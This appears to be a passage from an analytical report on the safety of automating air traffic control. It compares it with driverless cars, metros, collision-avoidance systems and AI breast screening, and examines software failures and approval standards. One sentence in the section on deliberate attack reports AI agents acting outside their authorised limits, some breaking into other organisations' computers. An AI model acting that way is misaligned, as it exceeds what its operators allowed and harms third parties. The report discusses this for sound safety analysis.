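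Waymo has since extended the comparison to all 271.3 million miles:

| Crashes per million miles | Waymo | Human benchmark | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Any reported injury | 0.67 | 3.77 | 82% fewer |
| Airbag deployed in any vehicle | 0.29 | 1.61 | 82% fewer |
| Serious injury or death | 0.01 | 0.21 | 95% fewer |

*When Compliance Data Masquerades as Evaluation* (2026) points out that these percentages depend on how well the benchmark matches the places and conditions in which the cars drive. The police never hear about roughly a third of human drivers' injury crashes, so Waymo raises the human injury rate to allow for them. Without that adjustment, the reduction would be about 74 per cent instead of 82. But Waymo also finds 82 per cent fewer airbag crashes without making such an adjustment, so the adjustment explains little of the difference between its cars and human drivers.

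The Insurance Institute for Highway Safety (IIHS), which insurers fund, reached a similar result by a different method. Teoh, Kidd and Riexinger (2026), in *Rise of the machines*, read reports of 736 crashes involving several companies' self-driving cars and judged whether a reasonable person would have reported each one to the police. Waymo's driverless cars had 64 such crashes in about 50 million miles, or 1.28 per million miles, which was 68 per cent lower than the human rate of 4.06. Waymo's rate was only 35 per cent lower in San Francisco and was 3 per cent higher in Austin, where its cars had driven few miles. The researchers thought Waymo's car was, or might have been, the main cause of 10 of the 64 crashes.

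Their paper is a preprint, and their judgements about what a reasonable person would report are subjective. About half of the Waymo cars in these crashes were empty, which left fewer people to injure. Both comparisons use an average of human drivers that includes drunk and distracted ones, and a sober, attentive driver would be harder to beat. Neither comparison covers motorways, and Waymo's cities get very little snow. The results also don't apply to other companies. IIHS's *Waymo’s driverless cars crash less often than people* (2026) says it is impossible to know how often cars from Waymo's competitors crash, because only Waymo publishes its driverless mileage.

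Hunter College and the campaign group Open Plans compared Waymo's driverless cars with New York's ride-hail drivers. They concluded that Waymo's cars were in fewer injury crashes but had 1.5 times the rate of crashes causing death or serious injury. Professional drivers are a good comparison because they are more like trained controllers than the average motorist is. But Miller (2026), in *Are Waymos Really More Dangerous?*, rejects the finding on deaths and serious injuries, which appears to rest on three crashes. In one of them, a Tesla travelling at 98 miles an hour hit a line of cars at a red light in San Francisco, and one of those cars bumped an empty Waymo. Three crashes are so few that the data are consistent with a true ratio anywhere from about 0.3 to 4.4.

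Waymo's cars haven't yet driven enough miles to support a claim about deaths, as Waymo itself acknowledges. In the IIHS data, human drivers were involved in about 2.2 fatal crashes per 100 million miles. At that rate, Waymo's cars would have been in about one fatal crash in 50 million miles, so being in none is weak evidence that they are safer. Over 271.3 million miles, they would have been in about six, but a fleet as dangerous as human drivers would still be in two or fewer about 6 per cent of the time.

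Fatal crashes also include some that the taxi could not have prevented by driving better, such as the one in San Francisco. In August 2026, a car in Dallas hit a man and threw him into a Waymo, according to CBS News' *Man dies after being hit by car, causing him to hit Waymo* (2026). The fall in serious injuries is a good reason to expect fewer deaths, but it doesn't measure them.

A low crash rate can also hide a fault that the software repeats. Waymo's cars sometimes passed school buses that had stopped with their red lights flashing. Austin's school district documented 19 violations, including one while a student was crossing the street. Most of them came after Waymo said every car had a software update to fix the problem. *US opens probe into Waymo vehicles over school bus safety violations* (Khaleej Times, 2026) reports that the federal regulator opened an inquiry in November 2026 into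 whether the fix had worked. Waymo says it has had no citations since March. Its engineers appear to have thought they had fixed the fault when they hadn't, which complicates the argument by advocates of automated air traffic control that a fault stays corrected once engineers fix it.

A driverless taxi can usually pull over when it can't handle a situation, but even that can be a mistake. In October 2023 a human driver in San Francisco hit a pedestrian, who landed under a taxi from Waymo's competitor Cruise. The taxi then drove 20 feet to the kerb with the pedestrian pinned beneath it, according to Bloomberg's *Are Autonomous Vehicles Safer Than Human Drivers?* (2026). General Motors closed Cruise in 2024. Teoh and colleagues say this crash was enough to end Cruise's programme, and the death of a pedestrian hit by an Uber test car in 2018 was enough to end Uber's, whatever the companies'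 average crash rates.

### Driverless metros

Driverless metros have been running for much longer. Lille has had one since 1983 and Vancouver since 1985. In its *World Report on Metro Automation* (2018), the International Association of Public Transport counted 64 fully automated lines in 42 cities, with just over 1,000 kilometres of track.

Driving a train is a narrow task to automate. A control system sets how far each train may travel, always stopping short of the train ahead. The train's computer keeps calculating its stopping distance and brakes in time to stay within that limit. If the train loses contact with the control system, it stops. Stopping from 80 kilometres an hour takes about 22 seconds and 250 metres if the train brakes at 1 metre per second squared. Passengers may then wait a long time in a tunnel, which would be dangerous in a fire, but the trains behind can stop too.

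Serious accidents have been rare, and most of the known ones had causes other than a wrong decision about where the next train was:

- In Osaka in 1993, a driverless train failed to stop at a terminus and hit the buffers, injuring more than 200 people.
- In Yokohama in 2019, a train left a terminus in the wrong direction and hit the buffers, injuring 14 people. A broken wire had kept the motors from receiving the command to change direction, and no other equipment noticed.
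- In Kuala Lumpur in 2021, a train carrying more than 200 passengers on a driverless line collided with an empty one that a person was driving manually.
- In Shanghai in 2022, a passenger died after becoming trapped at the platform doors of a driverless line.

The Kuala Lumpur collision shows the danger of mixing automatic and manual operation, which air traffic control would have to do for years. The closest parallel to LaGuardia is a 2009 collision on the Washington metro, in which a train running automatically with an operator aboard hit a stationary train, killing nine people. The NTSB found that a faulty track circuit had failed to detect the stationary train, so the control system treated the track as clear. The operator saw the train and braked, but too late to prevent the collision.

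This record can't show how much safer a driverless metro is than one with drivers. Most modern lines with drivers also have equipment that brakes the train if the driver passes a stop signal, so the comparison is with drivers who have automatic protection. The record also can't show a failure rate of 10⁻⁹ per hour. A thousand driverless trains running 18 hours a day would accumulate about 66 million hours in ten years. Even if none had a fatal collision in that time, the 95 per cent upper bound on the rate of fatal collisions would be 4.6 × 10⁻⁸ per hour.

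Confidence in driverless metros comes as much from their design as from their record. Fences, tunnels and, on many lines, platform doors keep people off the track. Trains can move only forwards or backwards, and stopping is nearly always safe. Cities paid for this simplicity when they built the lines, but air traffic providers can't simplify the sky in the same way.

### Collision-avoidance equipment in airliners

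Airliners already carry a machine whose instructions take priority over a controller's. The Traffic Alert and Collision Avoidance System (TCAS) tells pilots to climb or descend when another aircraft is about to come dangerously close. The FAA's booklet *Introduction to TCAS II Version 7.1* (2011) explains how it chooses:

1. About once a second, TCAS sends out a radio signal, and the transponders on nearby aircraft reply. The delay gives the distance, and the reply contains the altitude.
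2. TCAS divides the distance by the closing speed to estimate the time left. At normal cruising levels, it alerts the pilots at about 48 seconds. It gives an instruction at about 35 seconds if the aircraft will also be too close vertically.
3. It predicts the result of climbing and of descending, assuming that the pilot begins to respond after 5 seconds and climbs or descends at 1,500 feet a minute.
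4. It picks the direction that leaves more vertical distance, but avoids crossing the other aircraft's altitude if it can get a large enough gap without doing so. The required gap at these levels is 600 feet.
5. It gives the gentlest instruction in that direction that will achieve the gap.
6. If the other aircraft also has TCAS, the two units coordinate by data link, so that one tells its pilots to climb and the other to descend.

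Suppose two airliners are flying straight towards each other at flight level 350, each at 480 knots. They are closing at 16 miles a minute, so TCAS gives its instruction when they are about 9 miles apart. A pilot who responds as TCAS assumes will be about 700 feet higher or lower when they meet. If one airliner climbs and the other descends, they will pass about 1,400 feet apart, but if both descend at the same rate, the manoeuvres won't separate them.

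ICAO's technical standard for this collision-avoidance equipment sets limits that depend heavily on what the other crew does. In a set of simulated encounters, the equipment must reduce collisions to 18 per cent of the number without it when the other aircraft does not have it. If both aircraft have it, the limit is 4 per cent when both crews respond to its instructions and 32 per cent when the other crew ignores them.

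Real pilots respond less reliably than the simulations assume. In *The Traffic Alert and Collision Avoidance System* (2007), James Kuchar and Ann Drumm report an analysis of radar recordings from the Boston area in which only 13 per cent of pilots' responses were as prompt and strong as TCAS assumes. In 24 per cent, the aircraft moved in the opposite direction from the one TCAS instructed.

### How ACAS X chooses

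TCAS follows rules that engineers wrote by hand. For its successor, ACAS X, they instead gave a computer a model of how aircraft and pilots are likely to behave, and a penalty for each undesirable outcome. The penalty is very high for a near-collision and small for giving an alert or reversing an earlier instruction. Mykel Kochenderfer, Jessica Holland and James Chryssanthacopoulos describe the method in *Next-Generation Airborne Collision Avoidance System* (2012).

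The computer works backwards from the moment when the aircraft are closest. For each situation *s* and possible instruction *a*, it calculates the expected total cost:

*J*(*s*, *a*) = immediate cost + the average, over the situations that may come next, of the lowest *J* available there

The results go into a large table before the equipment flies. In the air, ACAS X estimates the positions and speeds of both aircraft, looks up the penalty for each possible instruction and chooses the option with the lowest penalty, which may be to give no instruction.

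Suppose, with invented numbers, that ACAS X assigns a penalty of 10,000 to a near-collision and 10 to an alert. If the chance of a near-collision without an alert is 1 in 500, the expected penalty for silence is 20. If telling the pilot to climb reduces the chance to 1 in 10,000, the expected penalty is 11, including the alert, so ACAS X gives the instruction. If the chance without an alert were only 1 in 2,000, the expected penalty for silence would be 5, and ACAS X would wait. Comparing expected penalties lets it avoid some nuisance alerts without a separate rule for each kind.

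Because the table doesn't change in flight, engineers can check it beforehand. Jean-Baptiste Jeannin and colleagues did this in *A Formally Verified Hybrid System for the Next-Generation Airborne Collision Avoidance System* (2015). They proved mathematically which instructions would be safe under stated assumptions, compared these with the table in a version of ACAS X then under development, and found situations where the two disagreed. This kind of check is possible because describing an encounter between two aircraft takes only a few numbers, far fewer than describing a whole sector's traffic.

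### Why pilots follow the device over the controller

On the night of 1 July 2002, a Bashkirian Airlines Tupolev carrying 69 people and a DHL cargo Boeing with a crew of two were converging at flight level 360 over Überlingen in southern Germany. One controller in Zurich was covering two workstations while his colleague rested. Technicians were working on the equipment, so the visual conflict alert and the main telephone lines were out of service. Controllers in Karlsruhe saw the danger but couldn't get through to him.

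The controller noticed the conflict late. About 43 seconds before the collision, he told the Tupolev's crew to descend. Seven seconds later, TCAS issued an instruction to climb to the Tupolev's crew and an instruction to descend to the Boeing's crew. The Boeing's crew followed TCAS. The Tupolev's crew followed the controller, who repeated his instruction without knowing what TCAS had instructed either crew to do. Both aircraft descended and collided, killing all 71 people aboard.

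Germany's accident investigators, the BFU, concluded in 2004 that the controller had noticed the conflict too late and that the Tupolev's crew had kept descending against the TCAS instruction. They also blamed the rules, which were incomplete and partly contradictory about what to do when TCAS and a controller gave conflicting instructions. Such a conflict had nearly caused a collision in January 2001, when the crew of one Japan Airlines jet followed a controller's instruction to descend after TCAS had instructed them to climb. A second Japan Airlines jet was descending as TCAS instructed, and the two missed each other by little more than 100 metres.

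In 2003 ICAO made it explicit that pilots must follow a TCAS instruction even if a controller says the opposite, unless doing so would endanger the aircraft, for example by flying it into the ground. Once a pilot reports a TCAS instruction, the controller must stop directing that aircraft until the pilot says the conflict is over.

The rule rests on two specific advantages TCAS has over a controller, not on better judgment in general. Its data is newer, because it measures the distance every second while a radar may take several seconds to update. More importantly, the two units have already coordinated which aircraft will climb. A crew that overrides its unit, even for a sensible reason, may move the same way as the other aircraft. The controller can't take part in that coordination and usually learns about it only when a pilot has time to speak.

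An automated controller would need the same rule and would have to stop sending instructions as soon as TCAS took over. If it learned of the takeover only from a pilot's radio call, it could repeat the Zurich controller's mistake more quickly.

TCAS is a limited precedent for automated control, because it acts for less than a minute and only after other defences have failed. It also depends on accurate transponder data and gives no climb or descend instructions within about 1,000 feet of the ground, so it couldn't have instructed the jet at Reagan National to climb. A device that cuts collisions to 4 to 18 per cent of what they would otherwise be is valuable as a last defence, but nobody would accept that result from the primary system for keeping aircraft apart.

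### AI in breast screening

The best comparison of people working with and without AI comes from Sweden, where two radiologists normally read each mammogram. The Mammography Screening with Artificial Intelligence trial (MASAI) randomly assigned women to this standard screening or to screening in which software determined how many radiologists read the images. According to The ASCO Post's *Interval Cancer Rate With AI-Supported Mammography Screening*, 53,043 women had AI-supported screening and 52,872 had standard screening between April 2021 and December 2022.

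The software scored each examination from 1 to 10. According to *Performance across different versions of an artificial intelligence model for screen-reading*, one radiologist read those scoring 1 to 9, and two read those scoring 10. The software also helped the radiologists spot suspicious areas, but a person still read every mammogram.

The researchers' main measure was interval cancers, which come to light after a screening that didn't find them and before the next one, or within two years. They are a good measure of what screening misses because doctors find them whether or not the software or the radiologist ever admits a mistake. The final results appeared in The Lancet in January 2026:

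| | With AI | Standard reading |
|---|---|---|
| Cancers found by screening, per 1,000 women | 6.4 | 5.0 |
| Interval cancers, per 1,000 women | 1.55 | 1.76 |
| Sensitivity (share of cancers that screening found) | 80.5% | 73.8% |
| Specificity (share of women without cancer correctly cleared) | 98.5% | 98.5% |

Radiologists using AI had 44 per cent less reading to do, according to *European Cancer Prevention Organization on cancer screening*. *Large Mammography Study Suggests Adjunctive AI May Have an Impact* (Hall, 2026) reports 16 per cent fewer invasive interval cancers.

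The trial showed that AI-supported screening was not appreciably worse on interval cancers, but it did not show that it was better. The rates in HealthDay's *AI-Supported Mammography Screening Noninferior to Double Reading for Interval Cancer Rate* (2026) work out to about 82 interval cancers with AI and 93 without. With numbers this small, the true effect could be from about 35 per cent fewer to 18 per cent more, which is narrowly within the limit of 20 per cent more that the researchers had set in advance.

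Screening with AI found about 75 more cancers but led to only 11 fewer interval cancers, so most of the extra cancers would probably not have been diagnosed before the next screening. Finding them early may save lives, and most were small invasive cancers that had not spread to the lymph nodes. But some might never have caused harm, and counting those would exaggerate the improvement in sensitivity. Longer follow-up is needed to measure how many deaths the software prevents.

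MASAI also tested only one version of the software, 1.7. In Norwegian data, the newer version 2.1 gave the highest score to 93.5 per cent of the cancers that screening had found, compared with 87.1 per cent for the older one. For interval cancers, the figure barely changed, at 44.5 and 45.0 per cent. An update can make software better at detecting the cancers radiologists already catch without helping with the ones they miss. Radiologists' skill might also change after years of working with AI, as with the Polish doctors who used it in bowel examinations.

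Still, MASAI is a good model for testing software in air traffic control. A provider could randomly assign sectors or shifts to work with or without the software and compare serious losses of separation. It would need about 320,000 sector hours in each group to have an 80 per cent chance of detecting a halving of the European rate. With 50 sectors in each group, working day and night, that would take about nine months. The provider would first need enough evidence to justify letting the software act on live traffic.

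### Features that made trust easier

Each of these cases had some advantages, though none had all of them. Metros run in a closed environment. A train or taxi can usually stop safely when something goes wrong. Waymo gets frequent feedback because minor crashes are common, and radiologists get feedback from interval cancers within about two years. TCAS and the screening software each have a narrow task. Waymo and MASAI also have a clear human comparison, which metros mostly lack.

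The table scores the three kinds of air traffic control on each feature. The scores are judgements based on the work as it is today.

| Feature | Tower | Approach | En route |
|---|---|---|---|
| Closed environment | No | Partly | Mostly |
| Safe way to stop | Partly | No | Partly |
| Frequent feedback | Partly | Mostly | Mostly |
| Narrow task | No | Partly | Partly |
| Clear human comparison | Partly | Partly | Partly |

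Tower controllers deal with planes, fire trucks, snowploughs and sometimes helicopters, and the surveillance system may not show all of them. En route controllers deal almost entirely with aircraft that have transponders and flight plans, though storms and emergencies still disrupt traffic. Approach control falls between the two.

Tower controllers can hold vehicles and departing aircraft where they are, and an arriving pilot can abandon a landing. En route aircraft whose separation is already assured can continue for several minutes without a new instruction. Pausing is hardest in approach control, because aircraft are close together and converging on one runway, and holding patterns only delay the problem.

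Feedback is good away from the runway because software can check every radar recording for losses of separation. At LaGuardia, the same check would have missed the most serious error of the night because the surveillance system didn't show the fire trucks. None of the three kinds can be compared fully clearly with human performance, since the official statistics leave out most of the accidents that controllers prevent.

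En route control scores best, which fits the choice that Erzberger and the Maastricht centre made. But adding up the scores would not measure readiness, because only some of the weaknesses can be fixed. A provider can narrow the task by automating only simple traffic, and an airport can put transponders in its vehicles, but neither can give an airliner a safe way to stop in the air.

The comparison is also limited because none of the four machines both relies on people to carry out its decisions and directs many vehicles at once. Waymo's software and a metro's operate the brakes themselves, but an automated controller would send instructions to pilots, who may mishear, refuse or respond late. It would also direct a dozen aircraft at once, so one bad decision could create several conflicts.

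A single failure can also do more harm in air traffic control than in driving. Waymo could gather evidence from more than a hundred injury crashes because most of them were minor and people kept using the service. A midair collision can kill hundreds of people, so waiting for collisions is not an acceptable way to learn whether an automated controller is safe.

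## Why no system can be called infallible

A program nearly always does exactly what its instructions tell it to do, which is usually what people mean when they say that computers don't make mistakes, but the instructions can be wrong. As Butler and Finelli explain, software doesn't wear out, so it is either correct or incorrect with respect to its specification, the written description of what it should do. Engineers can check a program against its specification, but they have nothing equally precise to check the specification against.

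Suppose a specification for approach control requires only that aircraft stay at least 3 miles apart. A program could meet it and still put a small aircraft 4 miles behind a heavy one, when the small aircraft may need 6 miles to avoid the wake turbulence. Tests against the specification would show no error, although any instructor would fault the clearance.

Whether software meets its specification therefore doesn't determine whether it is safe. Flight-control software on the Boeing 737 MAX worked as designed in two crashes that killed 346 people. A British flight-planning program failed because its code left out something its specification required, and nobody was hurt.

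### A wrong assumption about pilots

Lion Air flight 610 crashed off Indonesia in October 2018, and Ethiopian Airlines flight 302 crashed near Addis Ababa in March 2019. Both were Boeing 737 MAX jets that had taken off shortly before. Boeing had given the 737 MAX a system called MCAS because the plane's larger engines tended to push the nose up in some conditions. If a sensor showed the nose too high relative to the oncoming air, MCAS adjusted the tail to bring the nose down.

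The NTSB's *Assumptions Used in the Safety Assessment Process* (2019) reports that the left sensor on the Lion Air flight wrongly read about 20 degrees higher than the right. MCAS pushed the nose down for 10 seconds, and the pilots brought it back up. About five seconds later MCAS pushed it down again. It did this more than 20 times in six minutes, and the pilots did not fully counter the last few.

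MCAS responded to the false reading as designed. Boeing's mistake was to assume, following FAA guidance, that pilots would easily recognise the problem and correct it immediately. It therefore classed an unwanted activation as "major", two levels below "catastrophic". The class determines how rare a failure has to be. Under FAA guidance, a major failure may occur about once in 100,000 flight hours, but a catastrophic one only about once in a billion, so misjudging how people will respond can loosen a safety target by a factor of 10,000.

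Boeing had tested pilots' responses to the failure in a simulator, but the test reproduced only the movement of the tail, not the faulty sensor that caused it. In the real aircraft, the false reading also made the control column shake to warn of a stall and set off alerts that the airspeed and altitude readings disagreed. The crews had to work out what was wrong while handling all of this at once. Robert Sumwalt, then chairman of the NTSB, said they "did not react in the ways Boeing and the FAA assumed they would".

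On the Lion Air aircraft's previous flight, a different crew dealt with the same false readings by switching off the electric controls for the tail, and landed safely. The assumption about pilots was also only part of the cause. *Lion Air Flight 610* (Molloy, 2019) reports that Indonesian investigators listed nine contributing factors, and AirlineRatings' *Lion Air MAX report finds Boeing, airline, pilots contributed to tragedy* quotes their criticism of MCAS for relying on a single sensor.

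Designers of automated air traffic control with a human supervisor have to make a similar assumption about how quickly the supervisor will notice a bad clearance. Testing that assumption by inserting a bad clearance into an otherwise normal display would repeat Boeing's mistake, because the fault that causes the bad clearance may also silence the conflict alert or show several aircraft in the wrong place.

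### One flight plan, two computers

On the morning of 28 August 2023, NATS received a valid plan for a flight from Los Angeles to Paris. The Civil Aviation Authority's *Independent Review of NATS (En Route) Plc's Flight Planning System Failure* (2024), by a panel that Britain's aviation regulator appointed, traces what followed:

1. EUROCONTROL's computer added extra waypoints to the route, as it normally does, and sent the plan on to NATS.
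2. The NATS program found the point where the aircraft would enter British airspace and began looking for the point where it would leave.
3. It rejected two candidates because they were not in the airline's original plan.
4. The next candidate was Deauville in France, whose code is DVL. The original plan did contain DVL, but there it meant Devil's Lake in North Dakota.
5. The program accepted the match, which meant that the aircraft would leave British airspace before entering it. Because this was impossible, the program shut itself down to avoid sending bad data to controllers.
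6. The backup took over, processed the same plan and shut down too.

This took about 20 seconds. The backup had its own power supply and room, but it ran the same software on the same type of hardware. NATS and the manufacturer told the panel that the backup was mainly meant to cover equipment failures. It could not protect against a fault in the shared software.

NATS had foreseen the problem of duplicate codes, and its design document required the program to handle them. The manufacturer missed that logic when writing the code. According to NATS, the failure required six features to occur together in one flight plan, a combination the formal tests did not include. The program had already processed more than 15 million plans in nearly five years. By the 3/T rule, that record shows only that the program would fail no more than once in 5 million plans, or about once every 20 months.

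The faulty plan also stayed at the front of the queue, so the program shut down again each time engineers reconnected it. They needed six hours to restore automatic processing. Meanwhile, staff could enter about 60 plans an hour by hand instead of the usual 800, and NATS cut traffic to as few as 30 flights an hour. The failure affected more than 700,000 people and probably cost between £75 million and £100 million, but the panel found no reports of safety incidents resulting from it.

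The panel thought the program should have set the faulty plan aside and carried on. NATS argued that shutting down was safest because the software couldn't determine whether the problem affected one plan or many. Shutting down is reasonable for a program that prepares data up to four hours before controllers need it, but it would be a terrible choice for one directing aircraft. If an automated controller and an identical backup failed in the same way, a whole country's traffic could be without instructions in 20 seconds.

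### The same average and a much worse day

Suppose a country has 100 sectors, and the controllers in each make one dangerous mistake every 1,000 days on average, independently of the other sectors. Now suppose that one program runs all 100 sectors, and that it has a fault which appears on one day in 1,000 but causes a mistake in every sector that day. Both arrangements average about 37 dangerous mistakes a year. The table shows how many days out of 1,000 would have each number of mistakes:

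| Mistakes in a day | Human controllers | One program |
|---|---|---|
| None | 904.8 | 999 |
| One | 90.6 | 0 |
| Two | 4.5 | 0 |
| Three or more | 0.15 | 1 |

The program has far fewer bad days than the controllers, but it makes 100 mistakes on its one bad day. If spare staff could handle up to three mistakes a day, the controllers would exceed that limit about once in 750 years and the program about once every 2.7 years.

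Even a weak correlation between sectors can make the daily number of mistakes much more variable. If each of *n* sectors has a chance *p* of a mistake on a given day, and the correlation between mistakes in any two sectors is *ρ*, the variance of the daily total is *np*(1 − *p*)[1 + (*n* − 1)*ρ*]. With 100 sectors, a correlation of 0.1 makes the variance about 11 times as large as it would be with independent sectors.

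This comparison overstates the risk from software, because many faults need an unusual trigger that would appear in only one sector at a time. Such faults would make copies of a program fail at different times, as people do. A provider would need to know which faults could be triggered in many sectors at once, for example by a software update, a change of date or a message sent across the network.

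The nationwide ground stop of November 2026 had a trigger of this kind. One new router in Arkansas sent a flood of messages that disrupted both main and backup lines, according to WSVN's *FAA leader explains how faulty technology in Arkansas disrupted air traffic*. MeriTalk reports that older equipment was receiving 1,000 connection attempts every four to five seconds. Bedford called the underlying flaw "a dormant vulnerability".

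The contractor, L3Harris, said it had completed thousands of similar upgrades without disrupting air traffic control, but this type of router had a much shorter record. L3Harris told lawmakers that 400 upgraded routers were in place but only 69 were operating, according to FedScoop's *Improper configuration, installation led to FAA nationwide ground stop, administrator says*. Officials counted at least 68 earlier installations without problems, WSVN reports. Sixty-eight successes are consistent with a failure rate as high as 4 per cent, and at that rate about 150 of the more than 3,600 conversions in the FAA's plans would go wrong.

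Bedford's explanation comes from a preliminary analysis that the FAA was still evaluating. On 2 December, Duffy asked for an independent investigation of how L3Harris manages the network, according to Travel Noire's *FAA Reveals How A Technology Failure In Arkansas Grounded Flights Nationwide* (2026).

### When the data stops arriving

Even a program that always made the right decision would need data on where aircraft were and a way to communicate with them. On 21 September 2026, the day the FAA launched SMART, a circuit failed at the Philadelphia facility that handles Newark's traffic. Officials tried to switch to a backup line and found that a construction crew in New Jersey had cut it, NPR reports.

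The FAA had already tried to prevent this. AVweb's *Telecom Failure Disrupts Northeast Air Traffic* reports that, after earlier failures at the same facility, the agency announced in July 2025 that it had installed new fibre connections with two separate paths and a temporary satellite backup. Newark still had no commercial arrivals for about eight hours, and by that night airlines had delayed or cancelled about 9,500 flights nationwide, according to Travel Noire's *How A Cut Fiber-Optic Cable Helped Disrupt Thousands Of Flights Across America*. These accounts rely on officials' early statements, which differ on some details. Duffy blamed an Amtrak crew for the cut, while New Jersey Transit said it happened at one of its own work sites.

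A backup is much less useful if it can break without anyone noticing. Bedford estimated that the cut line would take 13 hours to repair, PhillyVoice reports. Suppose two lines each fail once a year on average, independently, and each takes 13 hours to repair. If staff notice every failure immediately, both will be down together about once in 340 years. If they discover breaks in the backup only through a monthly test, a break will go unnoticed for about 15 days on average, and both lines will be down together about once in 23 years.

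A total loss of data is obvious, but partial or outdated data can be more dangerous because a program may treat missing data as an empty runway. An automated controller relying on LaGuardia's surveillance system would have made this mistake. Software can check the age of each position and widen its margins as the data gets older, but neither it nor a human controller can recover missing positions.

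### Situations missing from the training data

A learned system can also perform worse when its inputs differ from the examples it was trained on. In *WILDS*, Koh, Sagawa and colleagues (2021) trained a program to recognise tumour tissue in microscope images from three hospitals. It was right about 93 per cent of the time on new images from those hospitals, but only about 70 per cent on images from another hospital. The tissue was the same kind, but hospitals differ in how they stain and scan their slides.

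A program trained on one country's air traffic could have the same problem in another country, or in the same sector after its routes change. Testing it on more recordings from the original sector would not reveal the problem.

Boeing's experimental system for steering an aircraft along a runway used a neural network to find the centreline in camera images. In *Formal Analysis and Redesign of a Neural Network-Based Aircraft Taxiing System*, Fremont and colleagues (2020) used a program to search a flight simulator for conditions that would make the system fail. The search found cases where the aircraft strayed far from the centreline or left the runway. Retraining the network using these results eliminated several kinds of failure, but not all.

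A learned system's confidence is a poor guide to whether a situation is unfamiliar and a person should take over. Hein, Andriushchenko and Bitterwolf (2019) proved in *Why ReLU Networks Yield High-Confidence Predictions Far Away from the Training Data* that a common type of neural network can produce answers with almost complete confidence on inputs that look nothing like its training examples. Engineers can add a separate check for unfamiliar inputs, but they have to show that the check works in situations they haven't thought of.

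Asking people for help can also fail if many copies of a system do it at once. In December 2025, a power cut put out traffic lights across much of San Francisco. Waymo said its cars crossed more than 7,000 junctions with dark signals, but so many cars asked remote staff for confirmation that requests piled up. The delays added to congestion. The cars could stop while they waited for an answer, but an aircraft waiting for its next heading would have to keep flying.

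### Deliberate attack

Failure rates are based on the assumption that dangerous situations turn up by chance, but an attacker looks for them. The flight plan that stopped NATS's computers was one in 15 million, yet someone who knew about the fault could have filed a similar plan on purpose and would probably have stopped the computers on the first try.

A system's average performance may not reveal its weaknesses. In *Adversarial Policies Beat Superhuman Go AIs* (2023), Wang, Gleave and colleagues trained a program to find weaknesses in KataGo, which plays Go better than any human. Their program, which amateurs could beat easily, won more than 97 per cent of its games against KataGo by exploiting a type of position that KataGo misjudges. The same trick worked against other leading Go programs.

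Attackers could also give false data to a program that works correctly. In *Ghost in the Air(Traffic)* (2012), Costin and Francillon showed that someone with inexpensive radio equipment could broadcast the position of an aircraft that doesn't exist, because the standard position reports carry no proof of who sent them. Control centres can compare these reports with radar, which makes the deception harder. A human controller might be fooled as well, but might also wonder why the pilot never answers the radio. An automated controller would need a rule for treating unanswered calls as a sign of a false report.

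OpenAI and Anthropic both disclosed in 2026 that AI agents had acted outside their authorised limits, in some cases breaking into other organisations' computers. A provider that used such agents would have to guard against them as well as against outsiders. This concern applies much less to a program like Hawk, which can only choose from a fixed set of instructions to aircraft.

### People share faults too

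Defenders of automation can reply that human organisations also have shared faults. Controllers in one country learn the same rules from the same courses, so a bad rule affects all of them. Engineers also share assumptions. Boeing told the NTSB that it used the same assumptions about pilots' responses when assessing flight controls on all its models.

Large numbers of people can also stop working at the same time. During the US government shutdown of late 2025, about 13,000 controllers were working without pay. FOX 5 Atlanta's *What happened the last time the FAA grounded all departing flights* (2026) reports that absences reached 20 to 40 per cent nationally, and that the FAA began cutting traffic at 40 major airports, initially by 4 per cent. The errors of 100 controllers are therefore not fully independent, so the worked example overstates their reliability. But staff shortages build up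 over days, which gives managers time to reduce traffic, whereas NATS lost both its computers in 20 seconds.

The better reply is that engineers can remove a software fault everywhere once they find it. NATS immediately put filters in place and corrected the code within 21 days. After the November ground stop, the FAA switched off the suspect function on about 60 similar routers, according to MeriTalk. In the worked example, if engineers removed the program's only fault after its first bad day, the program would make no more dangerous mistakes, while the controllers would still make about 37 a year.

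Over a long enough period, this advantage could outweigh the harm of the bad day. But a real program is likely to have more than one fault, and each may have to cause a failure before anyone finds it. A correction can also do damage if it goes everywhere at once. In July 2024 the security company CrowdStrike sent out a faulty update that crashed about 8.5 million Windows computers, by Microsoft's estimate, and disrupted airlines around the world. A provider could avoid this by updating one control centre at a time, but the others would keep running the faulty software while they waited.

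Corrections are even less dependable for learned systems. KataGo's developers trained it against the trick that had beaten it. *Can Go AIs Be Adversarially Robust?* (Tseng et al., 2024) then tested that defence and two others, and newly trained opponents beat all three.

Engineers also have to agree on which product to fix. L3Harris said it had asked the maker of the routers that malfunctioned in November to change their software. Hewlett Packard Enterprise, which makes the new routers, told the Associated Press that nobody had asked it to update anything, WSVN reports. Cisco, which made the older ones, did not comment.

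## What should be shown before such a system is trusted

Air traffic providers already put new software into service on the claim that it is safe enough for a stated use, not that it is infallible. They set out the argument and evidence in a safety case, which a regulator can examine before the software goes live.

### How regulators approve air traffic software today

The work starts with a hazard analysis. Engineers list the ways each function could go wrong, such as sending a dangerous clearance, sending a good one too late or sending none at all. They work out the worst result that could credibly follow and give each hazard a severity class. ESARR 4, the EUROCONTROL requirement that set the ceiling of 1.55 × 10⁻⁸ accidents per flight hour, has five classes:

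| Class | Typical event |
|---|---|
| 1. Accident | Two aircraft collide |
| 2. Serious incident | Aircraft pass at less than half the separation minimum, and nobody has the situation under control |
| 3. Major incident | Aircraft pass at less than half the minimum with the situation under control, or at more than half without full control |
| 4. Significant incident | Aircraft pass at more than half the minimum with the situation under control, or workload rises |
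| 5. No immediate effect | A fault that doesn't affect safety straight away |

The two airliners in the crossing example would pass 2.8 miles apart, slightly more than half the 5-mile minimum. That would be a significant incident if the controller had the situation under control and a major one if nobody had noticed. Because engineers classify a hazard by its worst credible result, software that can put two aircraft on a collision course belongs in class 1.

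The severity of a possible failure largely determines how strictly developers have to work. The main standard for software in ground-based air traffic systems is DO-278A, known in Europe as ED-109A. It has six assurance levels, from AL1, the strictest, to AL6. Developers write down each requirement and trace it to the code that implements it and the test that checks it. They also trace the code back to the requirements, to make sure the program does nothing beyond them. At the stricter levels, people other than the developers have to do more of the checking.

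The level also determines how thoroughly the code must be tested. Suppose a program rejects a clearance if two aircraft would be less than 5 miles apart horizontally and less than 1,000 feet apart vertically. At AL3, tests must run every statement, which one test can do here. At AL2, they must also produce both outcomes, rejecting the clearance and not rejecting it, which takes two tests. At AL1, they must show that each condition can change the result by itself, which takes three: one with both distances too small, one with only the horizontal distance too small and one with only the vertical distance too small.

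AL1 means that people looked very hard for mistakes, and nobody knows how to convert that into a failure rate such as 10⁻⁹ per hour. *Software Reliability and the Misuse of Statistics* (Daniels and Tudor, 2022) quotes a warning from DO-178C, the equivalent standard for software on aircraft, that an assurance level is not a failure rate.

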